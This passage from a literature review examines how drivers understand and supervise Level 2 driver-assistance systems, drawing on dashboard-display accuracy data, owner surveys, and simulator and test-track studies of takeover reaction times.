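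These figures depend heavily on openpilot. The estimated hidden state follows openpilot's confidence so closely that openpilot is in effect the reference. Counting the low-confidence seconds in which the display showed "not detected" gives 45%, almost the same as the model's 47%. If a car's own camera could read a line that openpilot's could not, the display would be correct, but that second would still count as silent. Openpilot's software is newer than many factory systems, and Wang and colleagues consider it more robust, but neither team could observe what a factory camera had detected.

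The two cameras may also fail together, for instance in low sun. They would then agree more often, and the model would overestimate their accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added increasingly strong shared errors to the model, the estimate for the display was 42%, 39% and 45%. Varying the cutoff for low confidence between 0.3 and 0.7 kept the estimate between 45% and 50%. The finding that the display misses about half of the degraded seconds holds under these checks, provided that openpilot identifies degraded seconds reasonably well.

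Honda's lead is less certain because it comes from one model on its own set of routes. The Honda also outputs a probability, which Yang and colleagues converted to "detected" or "not detected" using a threshold of 0.5, whereas they read the state of Toyota's display directly. This difference may explain some of the gap.

### What changes the display

If the display reflected how well the camera could see the lane markings, "not detected" should appear more often on faded markings than on clear ones. It appeared in 23% of seconds on faded markings and 14% on clear ones in the Hyundais, and in 9% and 5% in the Honda. In the Toyotas, it appeared less often on faded markings (21% of seconds) than on clear ones (31%), although that difference was borderline statistically significant.

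One reason is that the share of time depends on both how often the lines disappear from the display and how long they stay off it. The Toyotas lost the lines about as often on faded paint as on clear paint, but seemed to recover them sooner on faded paint. Overall, a car's model alone predicted what the display showed nearly as well as the model, markings, light, traffic and speed together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model alone scored 0.73 and all five factors together scored 0.80.

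Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021), in *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads*, found a much stronger link between paint and detection. They drove 200 kilometers with an instrument that measures how strongly road markings reflect light. Its readings correctly predicted, in 92% to 98% of cases, whether the car's lane departure warning system would detect the line. They tested one system and measured the paint itself, whereas Yang and colleagues compared several makes using labels that an AI model assigned from video. Those labels may be too coarse to reveal the same link. Even so, a driver who changes cars would encounter the differences between makes.

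OpenLKA's difficult clips overstate how often trouble occurs on an ordinary trip. Mahlberg, Sakhare and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data*, filmed the instrument panel of a Subaru over more than 2,500 miles of Indiana interstates in the summer of 2020. The panel showed both lines as detected about 80% of the time. The following winter, they read the status from a Lincoln's network instead, and the figure was about 92%. Roadwork and temporary markings explained much of the difference, and sun glare and road salt also hid lines. They used the display to grade the markings, so they did not test whether the display was right. But even on interstates, the lines on a dashboard come and go many times in a long drive.

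### Weaving in the silent seconds

In 78% of the 216 silent seconds per hour in Yang and colleagues' data, the driver was already steering, mostly through sharp turns at low speed, so the display mattered little. In the other 48 seconds, the driver was "not in control," meaning that they put less than the car's median torque on the wheel over the next three seconds. Drivers applied far less torque when Toyota's log showed that lane keeping was steering, which supports that threshold. But the measure cannot distinguish a driver who has let go from one who is resting both hands on the wheel and watching closely.

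Yang and colleagues measured how much the car weaved over those three seconds by its *standard deviation of lateral position* (SDLP), the spread of its positions across the lane. They compared silent seconds with seconds in which the display showed "detected" and openpilot was also confident, again with the driver not in control. The median SDLP was 12.2 centimeters after silent seconds and 4.2 centimeters after the others. Much of that gap arose because silent seconds tended to occur on slower, more winding roads. After adjusting for speed, curves and car model, they put the difference at 5.4 centimeters, or about 60%. The car also moved more than half a meter sideways after 46% of silent seconds and 6% of the others.

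The positions came from openpilot's lane readings, which are noisiest when its confidence is low, so some of the apparent weaving could be measurement error. Yang and colleagues reply that the difference was as large on clear markings and in daylight, where readings are most reliable. This only partly addresses the problem, because openpilot was by definition unsure during every silent second, even on clear markings. Matching precise satellite positions to a detailed lane map would settle how much of the weaving was real.

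A detection status also does not show whether the car is steering. The median speed in these seconds was 36 km/h (22 mph), well below the range in which Honda's lane centering works, so some of the cars may have been giving no steering help. Drivers can mistake detection for steering, as with Hyundai's two green lights.

Drivers steered hard more often after silent seconds, in 27% of cases against 6%, but the difference vanished once Yang and colleagues accounted for how sharply the road was bending. The same adjustment removed the difference between "not detected" and "detected" readings, where "not detected" had been followed by 1.65 times as many hard steering inputs. Drivers were steering for the road, with no sign that they had noticed a problem that the display did not show, or that the display influenced them. They may still have reacted in ways that a torque sensor does not record,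 such as tightening their grip or looking up.

### Dropouts with little notice

Researchers can see when assistance stops altogether by driving the cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018), a research body funded by US insurers, drove five cars about six times each on each of three curves and three hills. The BMW 5 Series's steering assistance disengaged in 9 of 16 runs on the curves and 7 of 14 on the hills. The Volvo S90's disengaged at the crest in 4 of 16 hill runs and re-engaged automatically when the lane markings came back into view, as Honda's and Toyota's systems do. Neither Tesla's system disengaged, but the Model S crossed a lane line in 12 of 18 hill runs, swerving as the system tried to locate the lane, and rarely warned its driver to take over.

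For *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), a report by the US motoring association AAA, six drivers took turns driving five cars between Los Angeles and San Francisco, about 800 miles per car. All of them found changes in system status easy to miss in a Kia Telluride because the icons were inconspicuous. The Kia also sometimes waited about two minutes before asking for steering input, so a driver could go for some time without knowing that the system had disengaged. The BMW X7's icons were clear, but one driver could not see the head-up display for most of a drive because of the sun and polarized sunglasses.

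A Cadillac CT6, which allows hands-free driving, had a light bar on its steering wheel that made the system's status obvious. Even so, 37 of the 52 events that drivers noted in the car were unexpected or mistaken disengagements, some in the middle of a curve with traffic slowing ahead. AAA recommended at least 20 seconds between the first notice and the moment the driver must take over. A prototype in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) predicts disengagements one to three seconds ahead.

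Lane centering and adaptive cruise control still switch off in newer cars. In AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), drivers covered 1,708 miles of busy Los Angeles freeways in five 2024 models. One or both systems switched off 57 times, about once every 30 miles, and drivers had to intervene in 55 of those cases. This happened about once every 22 miles in the three cars that require hands on the wheel and about once every 69 miles in the two hands-free cars. The hands-free cars also asked drivers to put their hands back on the wheel 126 times, which AAA counted separately because the steering and cruise control kept working.

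The count of 57 events may be low because test drivers marked each one by pressing a button, which would leave out any dropout that nobody noticed. Although these drivers had studied the icons and alerts beforehand, AAA concluded that drivers can miss them, particularly when looking at the road, and keep believing that the system is working.

Checking the display more often would have helped drivers of the Kia, which showed the information they needed. It would have done little for the Cadillac's drivers, who saw the light change but had no time to prepare. If the display doesn't change when the system stops steering, it can mislead even a driver who watches it closely.

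## What owners know and expect: surveys and interviews

Even a display that is always right helps only drivers who know what their car can do, and many owners do not know which functions their car has. Most research on mode awareness tests only whether drivers know which functions are active, on the assumption that they already know this.

### Whether the car has it

Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 Americans who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. They included only models that the US magazine Consumer Reports listed as having both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard on every version. Respondents read a short description of each function, said whether their car had it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Since every car had both functions, the researchers counted any "no" as wrong. By that measure, 29.4%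 were wrong about lane-keeping assistance and 17.1% about adaptive cruise control.

Of the respondents, 77.5% were very or fully confident in their answers about lane-keeping assistance, compared with 73.4% for adaptive cruise control. Confident people were right more often than doubtful ones, but the most confident were right less often than their confidence implied, especially about lane-keeping assistance.

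Apart from the function itself, the car's age mattered most. The estimated share of owners who were right about lane-keeping assistance rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models. For adaptive cruise control, it rose from about 80% to 94%. The owner's age, gender and years of holding a license made no clear difference. Compared with commuters, people who mainly drove to drop off or pick up others had nearly twice the odds of being right, perhaps because some of them drive for a living.

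Mohammad and colleagues suggest that newer cars have more standardized equipment and clearer displays. The list could also produce part of the trend. If it wrongly included some models on which the function was still optional in 2021, owners who correctly answered "no" would count as wrong. Such cases would become rarer in later years as carmakers made the function standard. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not a record of each respondent's car, and they recommend checking answers against factory build data.

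Mohammad and colleagues also asked respondents why they were confident or doubtful. Among confident respondents, those who were right were more likely to have used the function or had a dealer explain it, while those who were wrong were more likely to tick "I don't know" as their reason. Among doubtful respondents, those who were wrong more often reported that they had never tried the function or had received no information about it, while those who were right more often blamed confusing names. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that drivers lack information and first-hand experience. But "I never tried it" is hard to interpret, because drivers who think their car lacks a function have no reason to try it.

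An earlier Dutch survey of business drivers found far less awareness. According to Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, between 65% and 83% of the drivers whose cars had assistance functions were unaware of them. The Dutch researchers looked up each car's equipment by its license plate and found that some drivers also claimed functions their cars lacked. The survey dates from 2020 and also covered other functions, such as emergency braking, so its figures are not directly comparable with the American ones.

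The opposite error, believing that a car has a function it lacks, is more dangerous for lane keeping, but Mohammad and colleagues could not detect it because every car on their list had both functions. A driver who wrongly believes that the car has lane centering may let go of the wheel, while one who wrongly believes that it has no lane-keeping assistance will keep steering and at worst be startled by a tug. The 29.4% figure therefore shows how many owners are poorly informed, but not how many are likely to rely on steering that isn't there.

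### What it can and cannot do

Mason and colleagues surveyed 3,466 US drivers in August and September 2025 for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The respondents judged 12 statements about lane centering and 16 about adaptive cruise control as true or false. The lane centering statements included a false one, that the system steers only when the car is near a lane line, and a true one, that sun glare may affect it. People who had bought their cars in the past five years got about 67% of the lane centering statements and 65% of the adaptive cruise control statements right.

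Guessing alone would produce about 50%. If drivers either knew an answer or guessed, a score of 67% would mean they knew about a third of the answers (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67). This is only a rough estimate, because drivers also hold firm but mistaken beliefs.

New-car buyers scored no better than used-car buyers but rated their own understanding higher. For lane centering, 38% of new-car buyers and 31% of used-car buyers chose the highest rating, which included feeling confident about using similar systems in another vehicle. That confidence could mislead someone who switches between a Honda, which resumes steering by itself, and a Tesla, which does not.

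Among buyers who reported having lane centering, about 59% thought they could use it without adaptive cruise control, 14% thought they could not, and 27% were unsure. This is possible in the Honda but not in the Toyota, and Mason and colleagues did not check the answers against the cars, so the share of wrong answers is unknown. But the drivers who were unsure could not have predicted whether canceling cruise control would also end the steering. About one in eight buyers recalled lane centering behaving in a way they had not expected.

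Owning the system does not seem to teach drivers its limits. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) compared 102 owners in the United States and Canada with 262 people who had never used lane-keeping assistance. The questionnaire on the system had 38 items. Some described real capabilities, and others described things the system cannot do or situations it handles badly. The researchers scored owners' answers against the manual for each owner's car.

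They then separated sensitivity and response bias, two quantities that a simple score combines. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells real capabilities from false ones. *Response bias* is a general tendency to answer that the system can do something. A driver who says the system can do everything on the list gets every real capability right and every limitation wrong, which shows a strong bias and no sensitivity.

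Owners were no better than non-owners at telling the systems' capabilities from their limitations, and they were more inclined to say that a system could do something. This may be because owners mostly see the system succeed in ordinary driving. A driver may also take a lucky stretch of road as evidence that the system can cope, as in the earlier example of the faded line. Non-owners who knew more about the systems trusted them less, but owners' trust was not related to their knowledge or their bias.

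The owner group was small, and the two groups answered slightly different questions, since owners judged their own car while non-owners judged any system on the market. Some "non-owners" may also have had a function they did not know about, which would make the groups look more alike but would not explain why owners judged the system more generously. A review of 59 studies for the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) also found that drivers often overestimate how well Level 2 systems handle bad conditions and complicated traffic.

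### What regular users feel free to do

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on than when driving unassisted. These included eating, texting, reading, watching videos and grooming.

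Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist are all Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road throughout. In the 2022 version of the study, Mueller and colleagues reported that 53% of Super Cruise users felt comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, and some users may have taken that as permission to look away too. People who choose a hands-free car may also differ from other buyers to begin with. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these two explanations, or separate users who were confused about the mode from those who knowingly took the risk.

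### Who is driving after the driver steps in

When a driver brakes, steers or accelerates while partial automation is on, all, part or none of the assistance may end. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 people, most of them living in the United States or the United Kingdom, what they would expect in seven scenarios. In the first three, the driver is using partial automation and presses the brake, turns the wheel to override the steering, or presses the accelerator to go faster than the set speed. The next three cover the same actions at Level 3, where the car does all the driving under set conditions. In the last, also at Level 3, the car asks the driver to take over.

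In each case, respondents chose whether the driver or the car would mainly control the steering, the speed and the distance to the car ahead. Kim and colleagues compared the answers for partial automation with 2021 to 2023 owner's manuals from nine brands.

| Driver's action | Task | Respondents who said the driver does it, Level 2 | Same, Level 3 | Brands whose Level 2 system stops doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
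| Presses the brake | Steering | 76.9% | 51.9% | 5 of 9 |
| Presses the brake | Speed | 87.4% | 82.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Turns the wheel | Steering | 93.9% | 85.4% | 5 of 9 |
| Turns the wheel | Speed | 46.1% | 43.4% | 0 of 9 |
| Presses the accelerator | Steering | 44.4% | 40.8% | 2 of 9, after a long press |
| Presses the accelerator | Speed | 86.4% | 82.3% | 5 of 9, after a long press |

Respondents mostly agreed that drivers take over the speed when they use the brake or accelerator, and the steering when they turn the wheel. At Level 2, they split almost evenly on who would control the speed after the driver turned the wheel, and on who would steer after the driver pressed the accelerator. Nearly half expected to control the speed after turning the wheel, but all nine brands kept cruise control running. The driver on the exit ramp in the earlier example made the same mistake. Tesla has since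 moved toward what these respondents expected, if the owner's complaint about the 2026 Model Y is right.

The error with the worst consequences was less common. Up to 23% thought the car would keep steering after they pressed the brake. In five of the nine brands it would not, so if a driver braked lightly for traffic and kept their hands in their lap, neither the driver nor the system would be steering.

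At Level 3, respondents expected the car to keep doing more of the driving after they intervened. About half thought it would still steer after they braked. More than 90% expected to handle every task only when the car prompted them to take over. At Level 2, more than 99% said they would keep their hands on the wheel after intervening, but at Level 3, between 23% and 40% said they would not, depending on which control they had used.

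The wording of the questions probably affected the results. Before the scenarios, respondents read that certain actions "may disengage" the automation and turn it off, which would have nudged them toward answering "the driver." The question of who is "mainly" in control also doesn't distinguish an override from a cancellation. In any car, the driver controls the speed while holding down the accelerator. Once the driver lets go, cruise control resumes in some cars and stays off in others, and respondents could have been thinking of either moment.

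Only 229 of the 838 respondents had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, so many were answering from what they thought a car should do. Their answers are most useful for showing what a newcomer or a renter would assume. Kim and colleagues argue that carmakers should agree on consistent rules, but because the answers were evenly split, any single rule for how the car handles its speed after the driver steers would surprise about half of such drivers at first.

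The brands also differ in whether lane centering stays on when a driver steers a little within the lane. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) report in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that Ford's and Nissan's stayed on at the time of their study, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not. Drivers who expect a small correction to end the assistance may hesitate to make one.

### Accounts of surprise

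Scenarios show what people expect the car to do, and interviews can add what happened when it did something else. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users by video about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that also worked off the highway.

Some users said the system disengaged for reasons they could not work out. One driver's car began beeping and prompted the driver to take control. The driver saw nothing that could have caused it, drove for about 30 seconds, and switched the system back on at the next corner without trouble. Another, who worked nights and drove on empty freeways, said that both systems "will disengage for no reason." A red steering wheel would appear on the display with a message to take over immediately, and the car would start to slow down.

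Others had trouble with the car's checks on their attention. One rested a hand on the wheel and still got warnings that no hand was there. Another got a red warning while wearing sunglasses and thought the glasses had kept the car from confirming that the driver was paying attention. Some users accidentally switched the system off by turning the wheel with the wrong amount of force. This is an easy mistake to make because Tesla's manual describes the hands-on check and the force that cancels Autosteer in similar terms.

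These drivers knew that the assistance had ended because the car gave a loud alert, but they didn't know why, so they could not predict when it would happen again. Their mode awareness was sound at that moment, but their mental model of the system was incomplete. Interviews are poorly suited to finding the opposite problem, silent deactivation, because drivers can't report a loss of steering assistance that they never noticed.

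Nordhoff and De Winter found their interviewees in online Tesla forums. Among the interviewees, 91% were men, 30% were engineers, and most had access to the test software. They probably notice and discuss disengagements more than the average owner does, so the interviews show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

### Answers and actions

The surveys' agreement can hide a shared weakness in how they recruited respondents. Mohammad and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, as did Mason and colleagues. Kim and colleagues used both Prolific and social media, and about half of DeGuzman and Donmez's respondents came from a similar site. People who take paid surveys online are probably more at ease with technology than most drivers, so Mohammad and colleagues think awareness among all owners may be lower than they measured.

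Payment may also attract people who don't qualify. Mason and colleagues removed 254 people who had said at screening that they had recently driven a car with one of the functions, but then said in the main survey that they were not familiar with any of them. Some may have claimed the experience to get into the survey, which paid $4.25. Others may have been confused by the names, which would make them the drivers the survey was meant to reach.

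Survey respondents also answer outside the car. Kim and colleagues' respondents read one sentence about pressing the brake, without the dashboard, chime or change in the car's feel that might correct a wrong expectation within a second in a real car. Surveys also give people time to think of the proper answer, and the 99% who said they would keep their hands on the wheel may have answered that way. In earlier interviews by Nordhoff and De Winter's team, some Autopilot users admitted to driving hands-free and to rigging the wheel to fool the car's checks.

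Survey answers don't always show how drivers will act. If two drivers wrongly believe that their car keeps steering after they brake, a questionnaire records the same error for both, even if one always holds the wheel and the other has let go. Correct answers can be misleading too. The three airline pilots understood their autothrottle but could not act on that knowledge.

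## Experiments in simulators and on test tracks

In an experiment, researchers can choose when to cut off the system's steering or push it past its limits, and film what the driver does. They also know exactly what the car was doing, whereas the teams that analyzed road recordings had to estimate this. They can interview drivers afterwards to try to separate those who did not know the mode from those who knew it but misjudged the system's ability or didn't bother to watch.

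### Knowing the mode and looking away

*Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring* (Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues, 2020) examines whether drivers who stop supervising at Level 2 are making a mode error or committing an intentional violation, meaning that they know they must supervise the car but don't. Thirty people drove a simulator for 60 minutes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their monitoring dropped substantially during Level 2 driving and kept dropping the longer the system worked without trouble. Interviews afterwards showed that more than half had known that the car was at Level 2 and that they had to monitor it.

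The interviews depended on drivers' memory and honesty. A driver who had been confused could work out the right answer when asked. But it is embarrassing to admit not watching the road, so the number of drivers who admitted it is hard to dismiss. The other drivers were not necessarily confused about the mode, since some may have monitored properly.

Two members of the team had earlier looked for mode confusion among drivers of a car that drops from Level 3 to Level 2. They expected the habit of looking away at Level 3 to interfere with the duty to watch the road at Level 2, and thought a short period of manual driving in between might prevent this. They tested 45 drivers in a simulator, tracking their gaze and interviewing them. They concluded that drivers' attention declined at Level 2 because the drivers had come to rely too much on a very reliable system, not because they had lost track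 of the mode.

### Seeing the obstacle and waiting

Drivers can also watch the road and still fail to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published experiments on a Swedish test track, and Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed video of 76 of the drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver was hidden in the back seat. The Volvo followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

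The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise the system and had given objects in the lane as an example of something it could not handle. Sixty of them had learned this in a classroom session. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 |
| Obstacle was an inflatable car | 30 | 8 |
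| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 |
| Reported high trust afterwards | 46 | 21 |
| Reported medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. Ninety-five percent of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

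Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, some seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. They had seen it briefly over a crest before the vehicle in front hid it again. But the high-trust drivers waited longer for the car to deal with it. The median high-trust driver began to steer 1.10 seconds before reaching the obstacle, about 21 meters away at 70 km/h, while the median low-trust driver began 1.91 seconds before, about 37 meters away.

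Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register, and the person acts when the prediction fails. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects to get close to an obstacle first, so the sight of it growing larger in the windshield alarms this driver later than someone who expects no help.

These drivers knew the system was on but misjudged what it could do, so by the narrower definition they were not mode-confused. Nor had they simply failed to learn the rules, since most had just had a lesson on them. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that the drivers rated their trust only after the event, so whether they had crashed may have influenced the rating. A driver who had just hit an inflatable car after waiting too long had an obvious reason to report having trusted the system. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had paid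 little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed or how early they steered. But avoiding an obstacle is a different task from correcting a drift. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which a car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers in that experiment intervened successfully more often if the car made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to pay attention.

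### When the steering gives out

In *Predicting takeover response*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) use the term "silent failure" for automation failing without explicitly alerting the driver. The system may deactivate silently, or it may stay on but reach its limits, as on a bend that is too sharp.

Sijun Shen staged a lane departure on a straight road in experiments at Clemson University. A sudden strong crosswind pushed the car toward the oncoming lane, and the partial automation did not correct it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers using partial automation took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for drivers steering for themselves. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 16 meters in the extra 0.58 seconds. Doing another task at the same time lengthened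 the reaction by up to 0.3 seconds. Shen and a colleague then switched off lane centering without warning, on straights and in bends, and again found longer reaction times than in manual driving.

Paula and colleagues wanted reaction times that courts could use after a crash. They first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road, recorded how each car ran wide in tight bends, and programmed the same behavior into a simulator built around a Volkswagen Golf. A UN regulation limited the system's sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². Since a bend demands a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*, the system could hold the lane on the simulated bend, with a radius of 190 meters, only up to this speed:

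√(3 × 190) ≈ 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h

The 32 drivers had traveled 8.7 kilometers when they reached the bend, and the system had made no mistakes. The set speed was 100 km/h, and the car took the bend too fast for the limit. One driver, who had little confidence in such systems, was steering manually. The other 31 crossed into the oncoming lane. At that moment 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for 15 seconds at a time.

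The averages give a rough timeline of what followed:

| Seconds after the front tire reached the center line | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | An oncoming car was about 140 meters away |
| 0.35 | The car told the driver to take over the steering |
| 0.37 | The driver's hands began to move |
| 0.81 | The driver began to steer |
| 1.46 | The steering wheel reached its largest angle |
| 1.91 | The car was back in its own lane |
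| 2.75 | The two cars would have met |

On average, drivers moved their hands 0.02 seconds after the warning appeared, so they could hardly have been responding to it. All of them said they had noticed the problem from the car's position. In the real cars, the warning had come even later, about a second after the car crossed the line.

Drivers took 0.44 seconds to move their hands to the wheel and start steering. Paula and colleagues call this the hands-on time, and a driver already holding the wheel avoids it. They estimate the whole steering reaction at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in earlier research on manual driving. They added up the uncertainty intervals around three averages to get the new range, so individual drivers will vary more widely. No group drove the same bend manually, so the comparison is less direct than Shen's.

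Half the drivers had used driver assistance before, and the researchers gave them an information sheet based on Volkswagen's and Tesla's manuals. Both halves reacted equally fast and spent equally long in the wrong lane. In a second event, the car braked hard for no reason with a truck close behind, and the driver could stop the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Only 7 of the 32 did so before the car came to a halt. Nine others put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and another nine didn't move their foot at all. Six of those who didn't move had read the instructions but, like the pilots who understood their autothrottle, could not use what they had read in the time they had.

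Other research suggests that knowing a system's limits may help drivers react faster. Paula and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers using partial automation took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake when their car did not respond to a braking vehicle ahead. In another, drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as manual drivers. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers began to respond to staged hazards later with hands-off automation than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision.

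All these measurements start from something the driver can see or feel, such as a gust or a tire on the center line. If the system stops steering on a straight road, the reaction time is counted only from when the car drifts noticeably, so the driver may have been without steering assistance for much longer than 1.27 or 1.74 seconds before correcting the drift.

### Help that pulls to one side or switches by itself

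A lane-keeping system can also stay on while steering slightly wrong. Romano, Maggi and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, simulated what might happen if a garage replaced a windshield and put the camera back at a slight angle. IIHS had found that misalignments of 0.4 to 0.6 degrees could make a car misjudge its position in the lane by up to about 0.7 meters. Belron, a windshield repair company, paid for the research.

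Sixteen drivers aged 25 to 35 used a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. The lane-keeping system turned the wheel toward a point one second ahead, but with too little force to steer the car without the driver. The researchers moved that point off center by 0.33 meters to the left, or by 0.66 meters to either side. With the 0.66-meter shifts, cars moved only about 0.1 meters in the same direction on average, and as much as 0.2 meters with some drivers. Drivers resisted the rest of the pull. On the motorway they made more small steering corrections with either 0.66-meter shift, and on both roads they spent more time within 3.5 seconds of crossing a line.

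The drivers did not rate the drives as more demanding or less comfortable, but Romano and colleagues think they probably worked harder anyway. They might have noticed the pull and thought it too minor to mark down, or corrected it without realizing that the system was at fault. The ratings can't settle this, and neither can the increase in weaving, because the errors always grew from one drive to the next and drivers also weaved more in a final drive with no error than in their practice drive.

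In *Adaptive automation* (2018), Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter tested automated steering that switched on or off when the driver looked away. In a desktop simulator, 31 people steered along an empty road at a constant 70 km/h. Six times per drive, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. In the "backup" version, they steered until they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, when the automation took over. In the "forced manual" version, the automation steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, then stopped and left the steering to them.

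The backup version kept the car closer to the center of the lane than manual driving did, and drivers found it the least demanding. Forced manual driving led to larger maximum errors than the backup version, and drivers liked it less. That is unsurprising, since the automated steering stopped while the driver was looking at a CD player. Level 2 cars do something similar when a driver ignores their warnings, although they warn the driver for longer first. Cabrall and colleagues showed drivers a yellow bar on the dashboard 0.75 seconds before the steering stopped, and a driver facing the CD player would probably not have seen it.

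The backup version could also confuse drivers. When they looked back at the road, the automation kept steering until they had watched the screen for about 4.5 seconds in total. During that time the steering wheel was disconnected, so turning it did nothing. When control returned, the simulated wheels jumped to match the steering wheel's position. All the drivers knew the rules in advance and had practiced each version. The researchers measured how well people drove, but not whether they could tell at a given moment who was steering.

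### Driving after the help ends

Drivers still have the habits they formed with assistance after it ends. In the dissertation *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, Miller (2018) measured those habits in 48 drivers from the Seattle area. Each completed eight simulator drives of about 20 minutes over three days. Thirty drove manually twice, then four times with a system that steered to keep the lane, then manually twice more. The other 18 drove manually throughout. In every drive but the first and last, all 48 also did touchscreen tasks, such as finding a song or dialing a number.

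With the steering on, drivers completed three to six more tasks per drive than the control group's progress would have predicted. They also drove closer to colliding with the vehicle ahead, measured in seconds, although the system had no control over speed. When they returned to manual driving in the seventh drive, they did worse than they had in the second drive, which had the same kind of tasks and no steering help:

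| Change from the second drive to the seventh | Had used lane keeping | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average glance at the touchscreen | 1.54 to 1.90 seconds | 1.50 to 1.50 seconds |
| Share of glances that were long | 22% to 36% | 19% to 19% |
| Weaving within the lane (SDLP) | Up about 16% | Down about 9% |

The weaving figures come from Miller's statistical model, which adjusts for road type, age and gender. Practice explains part of the gap between the groups, since the control group had steered while using the touchscreen on four more drives, but it cannot explain why the lane-keeping group got worse than at the start. The effect on weaving seems to have been short-lived. In the eighth drive, which had no touchscreen tasks, the lane-keeping group weaved only about 4% more than in its first drive, while the control group weaved about 13% less.

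Drivers who trusted the system most got worse by the largest amount, but they also tended to drive more riskily in general, so trust may not have been the cause.

Miller's drivers were steering for themselves and presumably knew it. After a silent deactivation, a driver would take the same longer glances at the screen while mistakenly believing that the car was still steering. At 100 km/h, a car travels 53 meters during a 1.90-second glance, about 10 meters more than during a 1.54-second glance.

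### How far staged failures resemble real ones

Researchers cannot ethically make a car drift toward a real truck to see what its driver does, so these experiments are always somewhat artificial. Drivers who know they are being tested might watch more carefully than they would on the way to work, in which case the experiments underestimate the problem. Or they might assume that nobody would let them get hurt and wait to see what happens, in which case the experiments overestimate it. Victor's drivers had two strangers in the back seat, one of whom regularly asked them for ratings, and the obstacle was soft. Paula's drivers could not be hurt, so the proportion who rested their hands on their knees may be higher than it would be on a country road with oncoming traffic.

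The failures also came unusually close together. Paula's drivers experienced two dangerous malfunctions in about an hour, whereas AAA's test drivers in Los Angeles had an ordinary dropout about once every 30 miles. Experiencing one failure probably makes a driver look out for the next, but this was not enough to keep Paula's drivers from crossing the line. Half of them had the false braking before the bend, and everyone who relied on the car to steer through the bend still crossed the line.

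Exposure was short even in experiments designed to track how drivers adapt. Miller's drivers used lane keeping for about 80 minutes, and a simulator experiment in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) had four sessions. Boos and colleagues saw monitoring decline within an hour, and it could decline further over years of ownership. Owners also have time to learn where their own car tends to fail, although DeGuzman and Donmez found little sign that they learn its limits.

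Many of the volunteers were young. Paula and colleagues recruited people aged 24 to 46 because drivers over 55 react more slowly, and the drivers in Cabrall's experiment were 26 on average. In Miller's experiment, drivers aged 45 to 54 took about 0.15 seconds longer than the youngest group to respond to a vibration while driving. The average older owner would probably take longer than the published times to catch a drifting car.

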